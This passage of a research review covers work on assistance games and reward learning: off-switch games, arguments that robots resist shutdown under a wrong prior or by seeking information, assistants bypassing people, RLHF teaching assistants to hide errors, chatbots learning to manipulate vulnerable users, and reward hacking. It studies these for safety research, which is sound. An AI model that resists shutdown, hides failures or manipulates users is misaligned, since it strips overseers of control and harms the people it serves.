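Making a robot extremely unsure of itself strengthens its incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Exaggerated doubt reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the method to complex systems.

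### The cost of full obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot an order at every step, which the robot can follow or disregard. The paper proves that blind obedience is the best policy only if she never makes mistakes. If she is noisily rational, meaning that she sometimes errs but is more likely to give better orders than worse ones, a robot does better on average by inferring her preferences from her orders and acting on its best estimate. It can combine the evidence from many orders and recognize some of them as mistakes.

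A robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it receives, so all of this gain comes from disobedience. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were the best choice anyway. Russell concluded in 2020 that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users.

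Disobeying an order helps the owner only if the robot has a good model of what people care about. Suppose three hotels differ in price and comfort, and the middle one is exactly halfway between the others on both. If the owner's preferences are a weighted sum of price and comfort, one of the two extremes is at least as good as the middle hotel. She orders the middle one because it is close to her sister's house. A robot that knows only about price and comfort finds no weighting that makes the middle hotel better than both of the others, so it treats the order as a mistake and books one of the others.

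In the simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too rich rather than too simple, and making them err on the side of obedience for now.

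They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first, say, ten orders and checks how many its model can explain. If too many are inexplicable, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. The test worked well in the simulations, though the simulated people were programs that behaved as the theory assumes, apart from the features the robot lacked.

### A robot with the wrong beliefs

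The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about *U* are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake.

In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. There is also a 10 percent chance that the robot's code has a plus sign instead of a minus, so it counts the −50 as +54. The robot does not know that this error is possible.

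A faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both of which are better than 1, so it takes the action whatever the person orders. The disaster happens in 5 percent of games and costs her an average of 2.5 points per game. She can never earn more than 2 points, so the game has a negative expected value for her. Adding an off switch does not help. The robot learns about her preferences when she reaches for it, but going ahead still looks worthwhile under every preference it considers possible.

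Carey then tried some repairs. A hard-coded rule to shut down on command restores the expected value to 0.9, but the robot will avoid situations where the human can give the command, if it is able to. A large reward for shutting down makes robots without the fault shut down as well. Compensating the robot for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if this leaves it slightly better off, for example because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

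Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey instead recommended a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify and which can override the rest of the system even when the rest is badly wrong. Carey thought an assistance game could probably accommodate such a module.

Milli and colleagues' test is a partial reply because it catches some wrong models, but Carey gives a case it misses. Suppose the robot cannot tell two actions apart and performs the worse one whenever it tries to copy the person. Its predictions of her behavior look perfect, so it passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely, never shutting down if that is the better action.

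The center has conceded the main point in the dispute, that the off-switch paper does not fully solve the problem. Russell's 2020 report explains that a robot with a wrong prior may come to believe that it knows people's preferences perfectly and then resist shutdown. The report claims only that the paper has "taken a bite out of" the problem and made the assumptions easier to discuss.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), by Freedman and Gleave, defends the approach by arguing that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and adds that Carey's finding did not lead researchers to abandon assistance games. This is a fair defense of assistance games in general but a weaker one of the off-switch result, because people most need an off switch when someone has implemented something wrongly.

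Freedman and Gleave also question the original game's assumptions that it lasts one round, that the person is rational and that asking for her feedback carries no penalty. The last assumption matters even in the hotel example. If interrupting the owner carries a penalty of more than 8 points, the assistant books without asking.

### A robot that can find out for itself

The game lasts one round, so the robot loses no later chances to learn or act by being switched off. Over many rounds it would, which gives it a reason to stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that the robot in their model can learn about *U* only from the person's decision about the switch. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to any agent with a settled goal, but accepts that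 uncertainty about the goal can make override an advantage. It also notes that the agent's deference depends on its other sources of information and the accuracy of its beliefs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI took this furthest in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose a powerful AI thinks people want one of two very different things, and that each is equally likely. A right guess is worth 100 and a wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 50 on average. If the AI lets people shut it down, they will pursue what they want less skillfully and reach 60. Accepting shutdown is therefore better than guessing, but the AI could get 100 by resisting shutdown and studying people until it knows which of the two they want.

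If one of the two is what people want, they end up with 100 as well, though they have lost control of the AI in the meantime. The problem is serious if neither is right, because the AI then studies people carefully, settles on the option that best fits its evidence and pursues it like any machine with a fixed wrong goal. If it cannot resolve some of its uncertainty, it maximizes the average over the remaining possibilities. If it can predict all this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. Because it is uncertain about the color, it asks people and then proceeds to make the paperclips.

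The post also relays a short exchange in which Russell objected to the argument's suggestion that learning values only moves the difficulty up a level. He said people can write an algorithm that finds the square root of a trillion-digit number, and prove the algorithm correct, even though nobody can write down the root from memory. He also maintained that the AI would still let people switch it off because, as the original paper argued, it starts from a weak prior and gradually converges on their preferences.

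Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he answered that if the rule leads to the wrong result, the AI still pursues that result and does better by extracting information from people than by letting them shut it down.

Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can write a prior broad enough to include what people really want. Russell's square-root comparison gives some reason to think that this is easier than listing human values by hand. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrower point about shutdown, which the comparison does not address. People hardly need the switch in the long run if the prior is right, and the AI's uncertainty will not keep the switch usable for long if the prior is wrong.

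### Misleading answers

Neth, a philosopher who presented this work at one of the center's annual workshops, argues that even a robot without programming errors might not defer. One of his arguments draws on the off-switch theorem's close resemblance to a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, which says that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Good's proof applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case prefer to avoid information because it may mislead them, as do some agents that are unsure whether they will update correctly. Real machines can only approximate exact updating, because in general it takes too much computation.

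His other reason, which is simpler and probably more important in practice, is that people lie about their preferences, deceive themselves and are sometimes misheard. Suppose the hotel assistant thinks *U* is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an infallible owner is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so the assistant stops asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2 percent. The more confident the assistant is, the lower this threshold.

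This also shows that an assistant can learn from its owner without deferring to her. At an error rate of 2 percent, the assistant loses nothing by listening to the owner's answer, but it would book the hotel even if she said no. Good's theorem guarantees that the assistant will listen to her, but not that it will let her switch it off.

One reply is that the assistant is right not to ask, because if someone almost certainly wants the hotel, a refusal is quite likely to be a mistake. Neth accepts this for an assistant with a reasonable prior. But the theorem was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that such failures may be rare. Neth answers that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently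 turns the sky orange.

The example of the sky is less damaging than it looks if the robot takes the risk seriously. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 99 percent chance of being worth 40 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −10,000. Acting then has an expected value of about −60, while asking someone who errs 2 percent of the time has an expected value of about 37, so the robot asks. It skips the question only if it has badly underestimated the chance or the size of the disaster, so in high-stakes cases Neth's objection is largely the problem of the wrong prior again.

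Neth sees a general dilemma for provably beneficial AI. Strong assumptions about the machine allow interesting proofs but may not hold for real machines, while weak assumptions hold more widely, but little can be proved from them.

### When the robot knows more than the person

The center's own researchers, including Russell, found a further problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the assumption of a perfectly rational person but gives her and the assistant different information.

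In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code is worth the following, and not running it is worth 0:

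| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her approval, she learns nothing about the code. With version 1.0 she should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and with version 2.0 she should agree. The average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and she refuses only with version 1.0. This raises the average payoff to 7/4, which no other pair of strategies matches.

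In this example, if the assistant could send a single word, "legacy" or "modern", she could make every decision herself and the payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to bypass a rational person if it can tell her everything it has observed, or if she already knows everything it knows.

Partial remedies can, however, make the assistant less likely to wait. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking, because her better information allows a more effective division of labor. In other examples, allowing the assistant one extra message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting.

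Although the model is built so that the person gains from all this, Garber and colleagues argue that its payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. She may then prefer an assistant that waits, even if the score is lower. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. The worry still seems realistic, because a very capable AI is likely to know far more than it can explain to the person at the switch.

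### Deference without uncertainty

Some later proposals no longer rely on the robot's doubts. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, including deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible and telling the truth, with the agent's task last. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in Garber and colleagues' game. Elliott Thornley's proposal, as *The Veto Variable* describes it, is an agent with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, which would not need to be uncertain about its goal. The original game has also led to new questions, such as whether corrigible agents remain corrigible in groups, which Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*.

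The theorem refutes the idea that any machine with a goal must resist shutdown. A robot that shares the person's goal, doubts its own plan and has good reason to trust her decision will leave the off switch working without any special programming. But the theorem gives designers no way to produce those beliefs in a real machine, and no protection if the machine is confidently wrong.

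## Learning what people want from what they do and say

A robot in an assistance game needs reasonable beliefs about what its owner wants, and the off-switch theorem assumes that it has them. Reward learning could supply those beliefs. Until about 2020, the center's papers on reward learning mostly proposed new kinds of evidence for a machine to learn from. Later papers mostly explain how the learning goes wrong, especially in RLHF.

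### A stated goal as evidence

Engineers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, but the machine later encounters others. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. The training maps she has in mind contain only dirt and grass, so her reward function has no penalty for lava. When the robot later comes to lava, it drives straight in.

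Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as a proxy reward, and so as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to pick proxies that produce good behavior, by their own standards, on the training maps. The probability that Alice writes a given proxy is then proportional to exp(β*V*). *V* is the true reward that a robot would earn on average by pursuing that proxy on the training maps, and β measures her skill as a designer. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward:

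P(*w* | proxy) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ) / *Z*(*w*)

*w* is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as time spent on grass, and P(*w*) is the robot's prior. φ measures how much of each feature occurs when a robot pursues Alice's proxy on the training maps. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written. The training maps have no lava, so its count is zero under every proxy and the weight on lava cancels out. The robot learns something about grass but stays as unsure about lava as before.

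This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot plans using averages. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses lava once, and a detour takes 8 steps. If the robot assigns equal probability to crossing lava being worth −50, 0 or 50 points, the average is 0, so the direct route scores −4 and beats the detour, which scores −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case among weights drawn from its beliefs. The direct route then scores −54, and the robot takes the detour.

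They tested this in simulation. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava covered 5 percent of the new maps. The method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain. It also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and nobody had told it that lava existed. It did less well when a classifier trained on the familiar terrain labeled each square first.

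The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the reward functions the robot considers is close to the true one. The experiments involved no human designers, and in the simplest tests the researchers picked the proxy reward functions at random. All five authors worked at Berkeley, one also at OpenAI, and they list the center among their funders.

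Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main remedy for excessive caution to be asking the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, instead of one for all of them, and combines the evidence from these proxies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses the same underlying problem, again starting from a true reward too complex to write down exactly. In its model, the true reward is the only link between the proxy and the environment the machine will face, so the designer has not tailored the proxy to that environment.

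### What an intact vase reveals

People also forget to mention some preferences because nothing has ever gone against them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot can learn some of these by looking around a place, because people have already arranged it to suit themselves.

Suppose a room has two equally short routes to a door, one of which goes over a vase. A person who doesn't care about the vase has a 50 percent chance of breaking it on each trip, and a person who does care never breaks it. If a robot starts out undecided and finds the vase intact after one trip, the probability that the person cares rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the vase is still intact after five trips, the probability is 97 percent. A carpet that looks the same whether or not the person walked on it gives the robot no evidence about whether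 they care about the carpet.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, generalizes this calculation. For each possible reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have ended in the state the robot sees, and it looks for the function with the largest total.

Shah and colleagues compared their new method in small grid worlds with a robot that followed its instructions literally and with two designs that penalize side effects. Both of those designs spared a vase that the literal robot broke, but one immediately smashed a toy train because the moving train kept changing the room. Only the robot using the new method inferred from a basket of apples that it should pick more. It was also the only one to put a battery in the train when its instructions were just to go to a door, because the other designs counted using up the battery as damage.

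The algorithm failed in a room where the vase was nowhere near Alice's usual route. She would never have broken it anyway, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it, while the two cautious designs did not. The algorithm must also be given, in advance, a model of how the world works and the features that might matter, which Shah and colleagues call unrealistic. Two of the authors came from Amsterdam and Stanford but did the work at Berkeley.

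### One formula for many kinds of feedback

By 2020 researchers had separate methods for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and several other signals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers most of them. The person chooses an option *c* from a set *C*, and each option corresponds to some behavior by the robot, ψ(*c*). The probability that she chooses *c* is

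P(*c*) = exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β*r*(ψ(*c*′)))

where *r* is the reward she has in mind, β is again her reliability, and the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. To use a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to specify only the set of options and the behavior that each one stands for.

| What the person does | What she could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | Picked the other | The two clips |
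| Demonstrates a task | Done it in any other way | All possible ways of doing it |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The movements that would result |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping now and finishing the plan |
| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | The behavior each produces in training |
| Leaves a room in some state | Left it in another | The histories that lead to each state |

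With β = 1, a person switches the robot off 88 percent of the time if she thinks its plan is 2 points worse than stopping, and 12 percent of the time if she thinks it is 2 points better. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two cases, it should raise the probability that the plan was bad to 88 percent once she presses the switch. The probabilities for separate pieces of feedback multiply, so a second piece of equal strength would raise it to 98 percent.

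The robot can also use the formula to decide what to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The weakness is that the robot often has to guess what options the person had. If it wrongly thinks she could have given a better demonstration, it will misread the one she gave. Stanford and Berkeley did the work jointly, and Open Philanthropy funded part of it.

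In its usual form, RLHF (the first row of the table) assumes that all the ratings reflect one set of preferences and that raters see everything that matters in both clips. Several of the center's later papers examine what happens when one of these assumptions is false.

### Measuring how wrong a learned reward is

Researchers usually judge a learned reward function by training a robot on it and watching what the robot does, which can be misleading. Suppose the owner likes A best, then B, then C, but the robot has learned to rank C above B. The robot goes to A, as it should, and the mistake stays hidden until A is unavailable and the robot chooses C over B.

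In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly. This is difficult because two functions can look different and still favor the same behavior. For example, a designer might give a robot a bonus for every step toward a door and subtract the same amount for every step back. Over a whole trip, these bonuses and deductions add up to an amount that depends only on where the robot started, so the best route is unchanged. Researchers call this *shaping*.

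Their measure, the EPIC distance, first removes any shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two functions' rewards over a sample of possible moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for functions that are equivalent on those moves and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023), a general framework for such measures, restates it as half the gap between the two functions once shaping is removed and both are scaled to the same size.

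Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze. They learned reward functions in four ways, trained new agents on each function, and scored the agents by the true reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, mixed moves | Score, original maze | Score, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
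| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

A short distance predicted a good score even in the changed maze, except for Mirage, a reward function the researchers designed to defeat the measure. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. An agent moving at random rarely goes there, so on random moves Mirage had a shorter distance than any of the learned functions. Adding an expert's moves to the sample revealed the difference, because the expert often got the agent around the wall and the random moves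 then took it off the direct path.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that the distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by pursuing the wrong function. The limit is the distance multiplied by 16/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, by the size of the reward, and by a factor that depends on how well the sample covers the agent's behavior. At γ = 0.99, 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600, so the guarantee is weak unless the distance is tiny.

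A larger practical problem is that EPIC requires the true reward for comparison, and researchers rarely have it outside benchmarks. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used EPIC where the true reward was available, to check reward functions built from a model that matches images with text. Researchers at Berkeley, DeepMind and OpenAI developed EPIC together.

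### What unlimited data would leave open

More data does not always help a machine learn what someone wants. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what a machine could learn about a person's wants from infinite data if that person behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Researchers at Oxford and Melbourne led the work, and Russell and Gleave were co-authors.

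They found that an unreliable rater can be more informative than a perfect one. With β = 1, a rater picks the better of two clips 73 percent of the time when it is better by 1 point and 95 percent of the time when it is better by 3. The machine can work out the size of the difference from these frequencies. A perfect rater picks the better clip every time in both cases, so the machine learns only which clip is better, and that is not always enough when it has to weigh risks.

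Most kinds of data are enough to find the best behavior in the environment they came from, but finding it in a different environment is much harder. Suppose a robot's owner often presses a button on a drinks machine that makes tea half the time and coffee half the time. Her choice depends only on the average value of pressing the button, so it fits a reward of 1 point for either drink as well as it fits a reward of 11 for tea and −9 for coffee. A robot that has learned the second reward function then moves to an office where the machine makes coffee 90 percent of the time. It calculates the value of pressing the button as 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 9 = −7 points and does not press it, although the true value is still 1.

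Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's results differ between the two environments, the learned reward for that action could be anything. The theorem covers demonstrations by perfectly and noisily rational people, if rewards can depend on how an action turns out. Comparisons avoid this problem if the rater sees which drink came out, but they give no information about events that could not happen in training, which is the lava problem again. Combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

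### Raters who want different things

Companies pool ratings from many people and usually fit one reward function to all of them. The function does not account for who gave each rating or why, although both affect the ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users are richer students, and that mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to a poorer student and −1 point to a richer one, whose time it wastes. Mentioning it is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But the richer students give 80 percent of the ratings and prefer answers without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it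 out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, ignoring how much each person cares. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value to users. Because ratings work like votes, raters can gain by misstating their preferences, like the housemate who pretended to want 26 degrees. One advantage of ignoring intensity is that a few people with extreme preferences cannot dominate the result.

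Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that people probably disagree, or that they were judging by different standards. The researchers tested the model on a public dataset from Anthropic in which half the ratings are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but they didn't label which were which. They then checked how often the model rated a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was a *jailbreak*, a trick to get a chatbot to misbehave.

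A standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25.1 percent of the time. The rate was 52.4 percent for a model trained only on helpfulness and 3.7 percent for one trained only on harmlessness, but the latter was useless for judging whether ordinary answers were helpful. One version of the new method, which scores each answer by the bottom of its range, reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4 percent, while a second version reduced it only to 20.3 percent. The first version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, against 68.2 percent for the standard model. The researchers, from Berkeley and MIT, measured these rates in reward models and did not go on to train a chatbot with them.

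### Raters who see only part of what happened

A user who asks an assistant to install software usually sees a summary or a log, but little of what the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied what RLHF teaches an assistant in this situation. The team came from Amsterdam and Berkeley and included Russell and Dragan.

In their main example, the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6 points. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, because a hidden error is harder to fix. Trying openly is then worth 1 point on average, trying with errors hidden is worth 0.5, and not trying is worth 0. But a rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it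 hid a failure, she values the empty log at −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 points, more than the 1 point for trying openly, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. RLHF would train it not to only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 80 percent.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If the log shows nothing after a success and the rater assumes the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long reports that she doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call these two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy that RLHF favors but that isn't truly the best shows at least one of them.

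One remedy is to build into the learning algorithm what the rater can see and what she believes about the rest. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, because the ratings were consistent with more than one reward function. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant hid errors, so the ratings do not show how much she dislikes hidden errors. The correction also requires a model of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

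These tests used simulated raters and tiny tasks. But Lang and colleagues cite experiments by other groups in which language models learned similar deception when trained on feedback from raters with limited information or time.

### Proxies that stop working

Even a good proxy can fail once a machine optimizes it hard enough. This is called *reward hacking*, and one example is the vacuum robot that tips out dust to collect it again. Reward hacking is hard to define because, if optimizing a function makes things worse, the function may never have been a sensible proxy. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy fit only the true reward multiplied by a constant.

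In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define "proxy" and "reward hacking" relative to some ordinary way of behaving, which they call the base policy. A proxy is a function that correlates with the true reward while the machine follows the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy earns less true reward than following the base policy.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars behave like ordinary drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. When a program optimizes speed, the correlation no longer holds, and commutes become longer than with ordinary driving. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in RLHF.

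The remedy is to penalize the machine for moving too far from the base policy. AI companies already do this in RLHF, usually with the KL divergence, which compares how likely the old and new policies are to take each action. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations the machine ends up in as well as its actions, because one unusual turn of the wheel can put a car somewhere it has never been. They also recommend replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which penalizes visits to rare situations more severely.

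For example, suppose a situation comes up 0.1 percent of the time under the base policy. If its frequency under the new policy rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, the KL penalty grows 26-fold and the χ² penalty 121-fold. The faster growth of the χ² penalty makes sense because there is little reason to trust the proxy in situations that are rare under the base policy.

Laidlaw and two colleagues, all at Berkeley, proved that maximizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty of this kind guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty has to be. In every environment they tested, penalties based on situations worked better than penalties based on actions. A designer still has to find a base policy that behaves acceptably, and the penalty limits how far the machine can improve on it.

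### Users whom the machine can influence

Chatbot companies can also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up clicks, which is free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this training could lead chatbots to manipulate and deceive users. The two lead authors came from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and from Berkeley.

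The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky behavior, and politics, with about 128,000 different openings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. When a booking failed, it claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

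Every user in these runs rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues added users who preferred sound advice to the therapy conversations. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that tested the model on typical users would probably not notice the manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change either.

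Two common safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the manipulation. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The main weakness of the study is that language models played the users. The researchers also described the vulnerable users in ways that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to spot than real people might be. So the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real users.

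Carroll had studied a related incentive in recommender systems, which choose what people see online. A system rewarded for long-term engagement can earn more reward by shifting people's tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measured this with simulated users. An ordinary system scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes its users ended up with. It scored −0.08 when judged by the tastes they started with, and −1.09 when judged by the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

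A second system, penalized for shifting users' tastes, scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. It did about 30 percent worse than the first system on the first measure and far better on the other two. The results support part of Russell's complaint about social media, because they show that an incentive to shift tastes exists. But the users were simulated, so the results cannot show that real platforms have changed anyone's views.

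The theory of assistance games leaves out a machine's influence on what people want. In CIRL, the person's preferences are fixed before the game begins, so the robot can only discover them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead models preferences that change and that the machine can affect. The same event can then be good by the person's old preferences and bad by her new ones. The paper compares eight ways of defining what the machine should aim for, including satisfying the person's present preferences or her later ones. All of them either allow some undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious to be useful.

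## What other researchers and AI companies took from the work

Most of the center's recent papers on reward learning study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that OpenAI's researchers traced to work other than the center's. The center is easily credited with inventing it because RLHF and assistance games both have machines learn a reward function from people. Journalists linked that general idea to Russell early on. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) described an entirely new way of programming beneficial machines and called it "most closely associated" with him. OpenAI had already trained language models with RLHF by then.

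The reference lists of the papers that developed RLHF show which earlier work the researchers thought they were using, and for what. They are more informative than citation totals, which can't settle how much others took from the center's work because they count passing mentions the same as work a paper relied on and miss ideas that people pick up in conversation.

### The 2017 paper and its forerunners

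*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the modern version of the method. Most of the team worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. The learned reward function was a neural network, and people kept comparing new one- to two-second clips while an agent trained on that function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The results on Atari games were more mixed.

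The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing. At the time, researchers could solve assistance games only for very small problems.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its algorithm as following "the same basic approach" as papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014. Its method of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Fern also led the 2014 work on assistance that anticipated CIRL, so he worked on forerunners of both RLHF and assistance games.

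Like the center's model of a noisily rational person, the model used by Christiano and colleagues assumes that the probability of choosing an option depends exponentially on its reward. They took this assumption from a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, so their model never gives the better clip more than a 95 percent chance of being chosen.

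Near the end of their survey of related work, Christiano and colleagues remark that their method "could also be seen" as a case of CIRL in which the person can act only by stating preferences. The description is fair and shows that they knew the CIRL paper within a year of its release, but nothing in their algorithm depends on CIRL.

The 2017 paper draws more clearly on Russell in its statement of the problem. It cites a 2016 magazine article by Russell on the danger of machines with the wrong objectives, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five co-authors published in the same month as CIRL. Amodei and one of those co-authors, Christiano, also worked on the 2017 paper.

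"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also cites Russell's 2000 paper with Andrew Ng on inverse reinforcement learning, but mainly to explain why the team needed a different method. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from demonstrations, and people cannot easily demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot, though they can tell a good backflip from a bad one.

### From video games to chatbots

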